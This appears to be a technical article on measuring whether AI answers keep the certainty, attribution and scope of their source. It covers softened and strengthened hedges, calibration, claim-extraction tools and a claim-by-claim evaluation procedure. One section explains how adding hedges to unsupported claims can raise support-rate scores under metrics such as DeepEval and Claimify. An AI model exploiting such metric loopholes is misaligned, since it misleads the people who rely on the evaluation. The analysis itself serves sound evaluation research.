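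An added hedge is unsupported if it expresses none of these. The doubt must also be about the hedged claim. For instance, the inspectors' uncertainty about the deck doesn't justify adding "may" to the claim about what caused the cracks. But the doubt can appear elsewhere in the source. If the inspectors had noted on the last page that they had not yet tested for salt damage, a summary of the report could fairly say "may have" about the cause.

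### Where the wording puts the doubt

A genuine doubt can still mislead if the wording assigns it to the wrong party. The table assumes that the system has only the original bridge report:

| Wording | Whose doubt it seems to be | Faithful to the report? |
|---|---|---|
| "Overloading may have caused the cracks." | The inspectors' | No, although the report entails it |
| "The report says that overloading may have caused the cracks." | The inspectors' | No, because the report says that it did |
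| "The report says that overloading caused the cracks, but I could not confirm this." | The system's | Yes |

The last version is faithful even if the system's doubt is groundless, because the official still learns what the inspectors concluded. Its smaller fault is that "could not confirm" suggests an attempt to confirm. If the system had no other document, "this comes from the inspection report alone" would be more accurate.

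Support rates can favour the worse wording. A strict checker could count "I could not confirm this" as a fifth claim that the report doesn't entail and score that answer 4/5, while Answer B, which misleads the official about the inspectors' view, scores 4/4.

### Hard cases

Suppose the search returns both the inspection report and the log that lists road salt as the cause. Each is definite, but together they leave the cause open, so the hedge in "overloading may have caused the cracks" is now supported. It is still a poor answer, because the official can't tell from it that the two documents disagree. Conflicts like this are common. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites research in which 57% of web queries retrieved contradicting paragraphs.

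Developers can prompt for better answers. One prompt in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) instructs the model to begin its answer by expressing uncertainty when documents contradict each other. A model could comply with a vague "may". Another prompt instructs the model to state which information is more reliable and why, which is harder to do without describing the conflict.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) argue in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that a faithful claim should hedge when the evidence is mixed. AI research agents, which read many documents and write a report, often hedge too little in such cases. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A judge model then rated from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. Across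 seven systems and four test sets, between 23% and 93% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues consider a material overstatement.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent concluded that one way of generating images "appears more promising" than another, when the cited papers showed this only under certain conditions. The agent hedged with "appears" but did not state those conditions. The score penalizes only conclusions that are stronger or broader than the evidence, so a system that put "may" in front of everything would probably do well.

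An outdated source can justify a hedge. Suppose the bridge report dates from 2020 and the official asks whether trucks can cross today. "The bridge may still be closed to trucks" is justified, because the report can't show whether anyone has done the repairs since. "In 2020, the bridge was closed to trucks until repairs were done" is better, because it keeps the inspectors' certainty and gives the date. But if the official had asked only what the 2020 inspection found, the report would answer the question and a "may" would be unsupported.

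To judge whether a document is outdated, a system needs to know when it was written. In one prompt, *Detecting Is Not Resolving* asks the model which information is more reliable, warns it that documents from earlier in the conversation may be outdated, and tells it to prefer the most recently retrieved ones. But a system can easily retrieve an old report after a new one, so retrieval order is a poor substitute for the date of writing.

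The hardest case is a source that states a claim without hedging when the model has information that casts doubt on it. In May 2024, a search engine generated answers telling people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. Pham Van and Tran argue that the model had better information of its own, but nothing in the answers showed it.

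Doubt about the glue fits none of the three kinds in the table. The joke isn't hedged, there may be no passage that contradicts it, and the model has read it correctly. The definition therefore needs an exception for cases where there is a specific reason to think the source is wrong and the answer presents the doubt as the system's own, as in "A forum post recommends glue, but it looks like a joke and glue isn't safe to eat." The exception wouldn't cover "You may want to add glue", which neither reports the post accurately nor rejects it.

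A model's disagreement with its source is not enough to justify adding a hedge. Pham Van and Tran tested models on questions accompanied by either correct or deliberately falsified facts. Without those facts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, so its memory alone was a weak reason to doubt a source. They also measured how much the supplied facts changed the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the first word of its answer. With false facts, the average change was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. A large change therefore shows that the model and the source disagree, but not which is right.

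Whether an added hedge is justified depends partly on how often that kind of source is right, so a forum thread deserves more doubt than an inspection report. It also helps to record the model's answer before it sees the source. On questions Qwen could answer alone, it was right only 8.2% of the time after it was given false facts, even when allowed to use its own knowledge. When it first wrote down that knowledge as notes, its accuracy rose to 67.0%. Llama's rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

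A correct answer may end with a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check with an engineer". The disclaimer lowers the certainty of every claim equally without misreporting any of them, so it is best counted separately from unsupported hedges. If the answer attaches the same doubt to one claim, as in "overloading caused the cracks, though this may be inaccurate", that doubt needs a reason, like any other hedge.

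General caveats may depend more on who is asking than on any evidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The answers included a caveat 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity and 99.2% when the user claimed to be a patient with a new prescription. Mentioning a prescription may call for some caution, but the user made the same claim before questions about ladders and grease fires.

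### Calibration is a different test

Calibration compares how confident answers sound with how often they are correct. If "probably" means 70% and a system uses it for 100 claims, about 70 of them should be true. Fidelity to the source compares how certain a claim sounds in the answer with how certain it sounds in the source. Testing fidelity requires only the source and the answer, whereas testing calibration requires many answers that have been checked for correctness.

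Calibration and faithfulness to the source can conflict. Suppose a town's inspectors identify the right cause in 70% of their reports and always state it without a hedge. A system that adds "probably" to every cause is perfectly calibrated but misrepresents every report, while one that copies the inspectors' wording is faithful but overconfident. An official who wants both faithfulness and calibration needs to know what the inspectors concluded and, separately, how often they are right.

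The hedges that models add unprompted are only weakly calibrated. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 142 factual questions without any source text. Each question had a complete version and one that left out a key detail, such as the chief's name in a question about which tribe he led. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Using the wording to separate wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

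Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but more than a third of them were correct. These figures depend on what counts as a hedge. The raters counted "I think" and "might" but not "likely" or "generally", and they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.498) until they reread the definitions and rescored the wording.

A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether the source supports its answer. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) tested scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. When the system retrieved only one passage, the link between these scores and source support could weaken or even reverse, because a model can produce a fluent, highly probable answer from memory that the passage doesn't support. In the cases prone to reversal, retrieving a second passage made the scores strongly predictive again. A system that hedged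 whenever its confidence was low could therefore miss unsupported claims and soften well-supported but surprising ones.

Hedges also don't express the model's own doubt very precisely. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sampled several answers to each question and treated a sentence as less certain if other samples contradicted it. They then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. When sentences without hedges were included, most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. That model's confidence differed fairly consistently between hedged and unhedged sentences, but not between one hedge and another.

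Models have trouble choosing the right words even when the input contains the probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose descriptions from lists, such as one running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually made the same choice for identical inputs, but they often used a stronger term for a lower probability. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not solve the problem, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning numbers into words. Most of the models were small, though one was GPT-5.4. This study is closer to a test of fidelity than the others, since the right description depends on the supplied numbers rather than on what later happens.

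### How hedging can raise a support rate

Leaving out doubtful claims can raise a support rate. Hedging them can also raise it, because weaker claims are easier to support. Hedging is harder to notice than omission because the answer keeps its length and covers the same topics.

Some metrics make this easier by setting a low standard. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* metric for RAG systems divides the number of truthful claims by the total number of claims, where a claim is truthful if it contradicts nothing in the retrieved text. Suppose an answer about the bridge adds that the cracks "may be deeper than a centimetre". The claim passes because the report doesn't mention their depth. DeepEval has an option to stop counting ambiguous claims as faithful, but it is off by default.

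The same documentation states that a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which doesn't fit that definition. DeepEval has another mode in which a different judge model checks whether the text supports every claim, and this check has twice the weight of the one for contradictions. Two teams could therefore report DeepEval faithfulness scores that measure different things.

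Other tools discard some hedged statements before checking anything. Claimify, the claim extractor from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), drops speculation such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". From a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the threats but removed the statement that the organisms "may not survive much longer". It also drops statements about missing information, so it would ignore an honest report of a gap. FactBench's instructions, which *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reuses, exclude speculation about the future unless the claim states a condition. *VERISCORE* (2024) excludes hypotheticals, advice and instructions.

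These rules make sense for checking facts against the world, because nobody can look up whether AI "could" improve healthcare. But in grounded generation, a hedged claim can be checked by seeing whether the source has the same uncertainty.

Hedging an unsupported claim can raise an answer's score. If a complete answer about the bridge adds "salt will crack the other six beams", four of its five claims are supported, so it scores 4/5. If it says "salt could crack the other six beams" and the extractor drops this as speculation, the score becomes 4/4. Deleting the sentence would give the same score, but with the hedge, the official still reads the unsupported claim.

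The rules don't remove every hedge. Claimify keeps attributed forecasts, such as what some economists expect a regulation to cost, and its instructions don't specify how to treat a hedge about the past like the one in answer B. VeriScore's prompt doesn't mention "may". The VeriScore score also falls if an answer has too few supported claims, so hedging could lower it. On one set of questions, 74.70% of GPT-4o's claims had support, compared with 72.71% for Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4o scored lower because its answers had fewer claims. A system could gain by hedging under these instructions, but they aren't evidence that any system has learned to do so.

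### Whether extra caution does any harm

The usual defence of extra hedges is that they do little harm. A reader who sees an unnecessary "may" might waste some time checking, while a reader who trusts a confident error could do real damage. Three quarters of the wrong answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues had no hedge, so models could be much more cautious.

But the benefit of added hedges depends on hedging the right claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner told them. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct statements. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on the errors that the AI hedged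 and 18 points on correct statements overall. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that misplaced hedges do harm. It also gives no sign that they help people tell right from wrong.

Showing uncertainty doesn't always lead people to check an AI's answer more. In a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches when the system showed uncertainty about the relations within its answer. Marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The experiment displayed uncertainty visually, so a written hedge such as "may" could have a different effect.

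Readers also learn less from hedges when they are frequent. In the figures from Sadi and colleagues, wrong answers were 2.2 times as likely as right ones to have a hedge, so a hedge was of some use as a warning. If the models had hedged every answer, that ratio would have been 1 and the hedges would not have helped readers spot wrong answers. Answer B has this problem on a small scale, because the official can't tell which of its two uses of "may" came from the inspectors and which the model added.

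Added hedges are hardest to defend in warnings and instructions, where they make an answer less cautious. Changing "the bridge is open to trucks" to "the bridge may be open to trucks" gives drivers a reason to check, but changing "is closed" to "may be closed" gives a driver who is running late a reason to try crossing. Similarly, changing "stop taking the tablets if you get a rash" to "you may want to consider stopping" turns an instruction into a choice for the patient.

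There is little direct evidence about these cases. The experiments above did not test what people do after reading a softened version of a source's warning, and the softening rates measured for scientific findings don't show which hedges were unsupported. Records of real conversations can't easily fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but not most of their later decisions.

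Even without that evidence, it seems unwise to treat all softened claims alike. A developer might reasonably tolerate an extra "may" on a background fact, but should count one on a closure or a dosage limit as a failure. An extractor that follows VeriScore's instructions would miss some of the most important cases, because it discards advice and instructions before checking anything.

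## Comparing source and answer claim by claim

To accept some softened claims and reject others, a developer needs to know which claims changed and how. A score for the whole answer doesn't show this. A program can identify these changes by listing the claims in the source and the answer, pairing those about the same matter, and comparing each pair.

The following procedure combines parts that different researchers have published separately:

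1. A model extracts the claims in the source without seeing the answer. Each claim keeps its hedge, its speaker and any limits on its scope.
2. A person or a model marks the claims that the question requires, still without seeing the answer. The other claims stay on the list, because they may justify a hedge or support an extra detail.
3. The same model extracts the answer's claims, following the same instructions.
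4. A program pairs each required source claim with any answer claims about the same matter, whether or not they agree.
5. A judge model compares each pair and gives five separate verdicts.

| Verdict | Question | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the answer say anything about this matter? | Present, missing |
| Content | Leaving certainty aside, do the two claims agree? | Same, partly the same, conflicting |
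| Certainty | Does one claim sound firmer than the other? | Same, softened, strengthened |
| Attribution | Do both credit the same person or document? | Same, changed, lost |
| Scope | Do both cover the same people, things, times and conditions? | Same, broader, narrower |

A required source claim with no matching answer claim is an omission. An answer claim with no matching source claim could be an invention or a harmless extra, so it needs an ordinary support check against the whole source. If the content of two matched claims conflicts, the last three verdicts no longer matter.

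### The bridge answers, claim by claim

Answers A to D don't change attribution or scope, so the table adds an answer F. Answer F replaces the first sentence of the bridge report with "The contractor found cracks in the bridge's beams" and repeats the rest. The table shows only the pairs that differ.

| Answer | Report claim | Answer claim | Presence | Content | Certainty | Attribution | Scope | Error |
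|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done | None | Missing | – | – | – | – | Omission |
| B | Overloading caused the cracks | Overloading may have caused the cracks | Present | Same | Softened | Same | Same | Softened claim |
| C | The deck may need replacing within five years | The deck will need replacing within five years | Present | Same | Strengthened | Same | Same | Strengthened claim |
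| D | The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done | The bridge is open to trucks | Present | Conflicting | – | – | – | Contradiction |
| F | Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams | The contractor found cracks in the bridge's beams | Present | Same | Same | Changed | Broader | Wrong attribution, overgeneralization |

Answers A and B have the same support rate and coverage, but the table shows that A omits a claim from the source and B states one with less certainty than the source does. The errors can be corrected by adding a sentence to A and removing a hedging word from B.

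The "softened" verdict on B doesn't yet prove that its hedge is unsupported. The judge still has to check whether any of the claims left unmarked in the second step gives a reason to doubt the cause.

### Which parts have been tested together

Fox and colleagues tested the first two steps together with a presence check on medical notes. Santillana combined a list of required facts with a method that extracts and checks the answer's claims. Du and colleagues measured presence and certainty together for phrases that contain a listed cue. Belem and colleagues paired claims across whole documents and compared their certainty, but did not check those results against human judgements.

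No published test seems to cover all five steps, or all five verdicts on the same pairs. The accuracy of the individual steps is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole, because mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If each step handled 95% of claims correctly, and the mistakes were independent, only about 77% of claims would get through all five without a mistake.

### Extraction can remove the hedge

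The most damaging mistake can happen before the program compares anything. Suppose the extractor turns "the deck may need replacing" into "the deck will need replacing", and "overloading may have caused the cracks" into "overloading caused the cracks". The effect depends on which list loses its hedges:

| List that loses its hedges | Complete and correct answer | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
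| Neither | Passes | Softened cause found | Strengthened claim found |
| Source claims | False alarm about the deck | Softened cause found, with a false alarm about the deck | Strengthened claim missed |
| Answer claims | False alarm about the deck | Softened cause missed, with a false alarm about the deck | Strengthened claim found |
| Both | Passes | Softened cause missed | Strengthened claim missed |

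The last row is the most worrying because the procedure uses the same extractor on both texts. The extractor may well strip both lists, and every answer would then pass with no sign of a problem.

Software that gives chatbots a long-term memory does something similar to this extraction when it reads a conversation and stores short statements for later sessions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, examined what happens to tentative remarks when such software stores them. One test gave Zep, a memory service that stores facts as links between people and things, remarks about whether each of twelve people had administrator access to a computer system.

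Zep never turned the remark that someone was "probably an admin" into a flat statement that the person was one. It did store a flat statement for 11 of the 12 remarks that began "rumor has it", and for all 12 that credited the claim to somebody. In those last 12, it left out who had made the claim. Zep also kept the original remarks, so a program could still look up the hedges.

Zep seems to keep words like "probably" more reliably than hearsay and attribution. In the bridge example, "the contractor believes that road salt made the cracks worse" would therefore be at more risk than "the deck may need replacing". But the test covered only one product and twelve people, and the absence of a flat statement doesn't prove that the hedge survived, since Zep might have stored nothing about the claim. Storing nothing would be safe for a memory, but in an evaluation the claim would be missing from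 the source list, and nobody would notice if the answer left it out.

Kwon also tested mem0, another memory product, with four different extraction models. Each model stored at least four of five casual remarks as confident assertions, but the remarks weren't hedged to begin with. One was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", which has no "may" or "probably" to drop. The result shows that extractors turn chat into official-sounding records, but it is weak evidence of how often they drop a real hedge.

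Kwon tested the simplest remedy, which is to instruct the extractor to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. An AI agent then used the stored statements to decide who should get access. For hearsay, its rate of wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%. For facts that the user had stated confidently, the agent made no wrong decisions and referred none to a human, so the instruction apparently didn't add unwarranted hedges. The results are encouraging, but they measure the agent's decisions rather than the stored wording, and the extractor still dropped some hedges.

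### CREDENCE and its rule on reporting verbs

Two recent extraction systems have rules that should protect hedges. In *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a model splits compound sentences into single claims. A program then checks the claims for leftover compound sentences, missing names or numbers, and duplicates, and repairs what it can. If problems remain, the model tries once more.

The CREDENCE prompt includes the rule "Keep the same modality/reporting verb" and forbids rewriting reported intentions as events. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence reported what people "said they thought". A FActScore-style prompt dropped the reporting verb and stated only the belief, while CREDENCE kept the verb.

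To see whether better claims lead to better fact-checking, Tran and colleagues ran the same checker, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, on whole statements and on the claims from both prompts. These are the accuracies:

| Test set | No splitting | FActScore prompt | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia facts) | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
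| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

CREDENCE came first on all five sets, but the gains are hard to interpret. On SciFact, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, although only 12% of the statements contain a conjunction that joins separate assertions. The rule for combining verdicts may explain part of the rise. The paper describes this rule once as a majority vote and once as rejecting a statement if any of its claims fails. The second version leads to more rejections, and about two thirds of the SciFact statements are false.

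No test isolates the rule on reporting verbs, so its contribution is unknown. The rule also exists only in the prompt. A claim that lost its "may" would pass all three of the program's checks and so would not reach the repair stage. Tran and colleagues separately report consistency scores of 95% to 99% for modality, but the word list behind the lower scores consists of 27 reporting verbs, such as "said" and "alleged", and does not include "may", "might" or "possibly".

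The repair stage suggests a way to protect hedges. On news texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims kept an average of 84% of the names, dates and numbers in the original, and almost all of them after a second attempt with a prompt that listed the missing items. A developer could treat hedges the same way, by searching each source sentence for a list of words like "may" and having the model redo the claims if they leave the word out. This would work only for hedges on the list.

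### TriQua and its qualifiers

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers for details such as time, place or conditions. The truck closure would become "the bridge / is closed to / trucks", with the qualifier "until: repairs are done". If an answer left out "until repairs are done", a program could detect that the main claim was intact but a qualifier was missing.

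TriQua prompts the model to keep words like "can" and "may" inside the relation, so B's claim would become "overloading / may have caused / the cracks". TriQua also makes attribution the main fact, so the contractor's opinion would become "the contractor / believes / road salt made the cracks worse", which is harder to mistake for a finding about salt.

The same prompt excludes predictions and speculation. In one worked example, the model should keep the claim that a chemical is "potentially carcinogenic". In another, it should extract nothing from a passage that includes a forecast that a plan "will likely destroy local businesses". The model could therefore either keep or exclude a claim such as "The deck may need replacing within five years". An evaluator who adapts the prompt for grounded answers should probably delete the exclusion.

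Liu and colleagues first compared TriQua's scores with human ratings of 157 short biographies by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ratings by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The difference grew to 9.2 points when an error in one qualifier made the whole claim fail, so judging qualifiers separately brings the scores slightly closer to human ratings.

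Two judge models also checked whether the extracted claims were true to the text. On longer answers about a range of subjects, they accepted 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's claims. A dropped hedge should count as an error in this check, so if the judges noticed dropped hedges, at most about 2% of the claims lost one. But if only a few percent of the claims were hedged in the text, 2% could be a large share of those. Nobody has reported how many hedged sentences keep their hedge after extraction, which would measure the loss directly.

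On short statements with the evidence supplied, splitting didn't help at all. The table gives F1 scores for two sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Method | Larger model (397B) | Smaller model (122B) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the whole statement | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

TriQua rejected more of the true statements, because a single failed part can make the whole statement fail. For a one-sentence answer, comparing it directly with the source is likely to take less computation and be at least as accurate. These tests all check whether evidence supports a text, so they do not show how well TriQua's format would reveal an omission.

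### Claims that are too small, too large or unclear alone

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) requires a claim to be indivisible, faithful to the original meaning, checkable, and understandable out of context. Indivisibility makes the other requirements harder to meet, because a smaller claim is more likely to lose necessary information.

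Splitting can go too far, as in CREDENCE's prompt, which tells the model to split "A because B" into A and B. If the bridge report had said "The beams cracked because trucks overloaded the bridge", it would become "the beams cracked" and "trucks overloaded the bridge", losing the causal link. An answer that changed "because" to "possibly because" would produce the same two claims, so the comparison would miss the added hedge.

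Claims that are too large also make it hard to see what changed. If the report's second and third sentences formed one claim, answers B and C would both get "partly the same" for content, and the evaluator would have to reread them to learn which half had changed. Extractors also differ in how finely they split text. From the same 200 long answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore extracted 10,686. An evaluator should therefore report errors per answer as well as per claim.

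A claim can also be the right size but unclear without the surrounding text. "It is closed until they are done" is useless for pairing unless the extractor replaces the pronouns. Tran and colleagues give a subtler example, a sentence saying that a website went offline because a database crashed at 09:18. After splitting, only the claim about the crash includes the time.

Filling in the context can introduce errors. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, VeriScore's claims were understandable on their own more often than any other method's, but on the longer answers fewer of them were true to the text than TriQua's. VeriScore sometimes added details that the text didn't contain. If this happened to an answer's claims, the judge would count the added details as errors in the answer.

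### Pairing the wrong claims

Pairing errors can cause the program to misclassify mistakes. If it fails to pair B's "may have caused" with the report's "caused", it counts the report's claim as omitted. It then scores B like A, which is the confusion the procedure is meant to prevent. Similarly, if it failed to pair D's "open to trucks", it would count D's contradiction as an omission plus an unsupported claim.

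Programs often find pairs by comparing embeddings. Kwon measured how similar various sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin", on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same claim credited to a user | 0.95 |
| With "might" or "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| With "probably" | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase with the same certainty | 0.90 |
| With "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| Different level of access | 0.86 |
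| Negation | 0.78 |
| With "but never verified" | 0.73 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

Most of the hedged versions are as similar to the confident sentence as a faithful paraphrase is. This helps with pairing, because B's hedged claim should match the report's definite one. But similarity therefore can't determine whether the two claims express the same certainty. A coverage score that counted any claim with a similarity above 0.90 as present would accept "Alice is probably an admin" as a full match.

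The same threshold would fail to pair a claim with its negation, so contradictions would show up as omissions. A safer design takes the few most similar claims as candidates, even if their scores are low, and has a model decide which ones are about the same thing.

The embeddings do encode the hedge. A simple classifier trained on them distinguished Kwon's hedged sentences from the confident ones without error, even for names not in its training data. The sentences followed a few fixed patterns, which made the task easy, but the result suggests that a classifier could detect certainty from embeddings even though overall similarity doesn't reveal it.

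The program must also let several claims share a partner. "Overloading cracked two of the eight beams" covers two of the report's claims, and a strict one-to-one rule would leave one of them unmatched and count it as missing. Tran and colleagues scored the same sets of claims under both rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Wikipedia sentences, the score was 0.87 when claims could share partners and 0.57 when they could not. But shared matching can pair a claim with one that is merely similar, so the judge must still be able to answer that the two claims are about different things.

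### Cost

The computation needed to compare every source claim with every answer claim grows quickly with the number of claims. The bridge example needs only 16 comparisons, but a source with 40 claims and an answer with 50, about the average that TriQua extracted from the longer texts, would need 2,000. Using embeddings first to find three candidate answer claims for each source claim would reduce that to 120.

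Extraction also takes time. Tran and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per compound sentence for Qwen3-8B on a single graphics card, and 27 seconds with all checks and repairs. With those checks and repairs, ten such sentences processed in sequence would take over four minutes. Larger servers can process many sentences at once, so these figures apply more to a small organization running its own model than to a commercial service.

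Fox and colleagues' pipeline costs 45 cents per medical note and gives only the presence verdict. Five verdicts need not cost five times as much, since one model call can return all of them. The procedure is still too slow and expensive to run on every answer in a busy system, so it makes more sense for a sample of answers, or for the few claims where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Can models give graded verdicts?

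In this procedure, a judge chooses between "same", "softened" and "strengthened", which is harder than accepting or rejecting a claim. At RAND, a US research institute, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. They wrote a set of claims about RAND's reports and asked AI systems to sort them into six categories of truthfulness. The categories distinguish errors such as partial inaccuracy and lack of support, and also cover claims that a reader must infer and matters on which opinions conflict.

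The systems chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time. Guessing would score 17% if all six categories were equally common, so the systems could make some of these distinctions, but they mislabeled about half of the claims, which is too many to rely on them alone. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested only basic configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models.

RAND's summary doesn't give the accuracy when the only options are true and false. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a post written by ChatGPT on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives an unconfirmed figure of 75% to 80%. Even if that figure is right, the improvement is smaller than it seems, because guessing between two equally common options already scores 50%.

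Models also struggled with graded labels in a larger study outside grounded generation. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models performed poorly, even with reasoning and web search, when they rated more than 6,000 political claims on the six-step scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Both studies combine different questions in a single label. A claim in RAND's set could be partly inaccurate because of a wrong number, a lost hedge or too broad a scope, and the system had to weigh these against each other. Separate verdicts would split that decision into narrower ones. This may help, because separate verdicts on listed facts worked better than one overall score for medical notes, and judges detected changes in certainty far better when they compared two texts than when they rated each alone. But nobody has tried it on RAND's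 claims.

People also had to refine or correct many of the claims themselves. Abdurahaman and colleagues had AI systems draft them, but the systems struggled to write complex, high-quality claims. Extracting existing claims is a different task from writing test claims, but anyone who uses a model to extract them in the first step of the procedure should still check a sample of its lists by hand.

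### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods for grounded answers. "Partly" means a method detects the error only in some forms or under some instructions.

| Method | Omission | Softened claim | Strengthened claim | Contradiction | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support rate | No | Partly | Yes, but not as a separate error | Yes, but not as a separate error | Source and answer | Rises when an answer drops or hedges doubtful claims |
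| Contradiction rate | No | No | No | Yes | Source and answer | Passes everything the source doesn't mention |
| Coverage score | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, as a missing claim | A list of what belongs in the answer | One serious omission barely changes the score of a long answer |
| One general question to a judge model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Source and answer | Misses most omissions or flags many sound answers |
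| Listing facts, then checking each | Yes, best if the fact is entirely gone | No | No | Partly | Several model calls, or one long one | Misses facts that survive in part |
| Editing the source and measuring the change in probability | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Token probabilities and a list of facts | Reacts to wording as well as meaning |
| Matching hedge cues | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the source has a listed cue | No | A list of cues and rules for linking them to claims | Can't detect a hedge added to a plain statement |
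| Asking which text sounds more certain | No | Yes | Yes | No | Two texts about the same matter | People often disagree about the right answer |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two lists of claims, a choice of what matters, and pairing | Untested as a whole, and fails silently if extraction drops the hedges |
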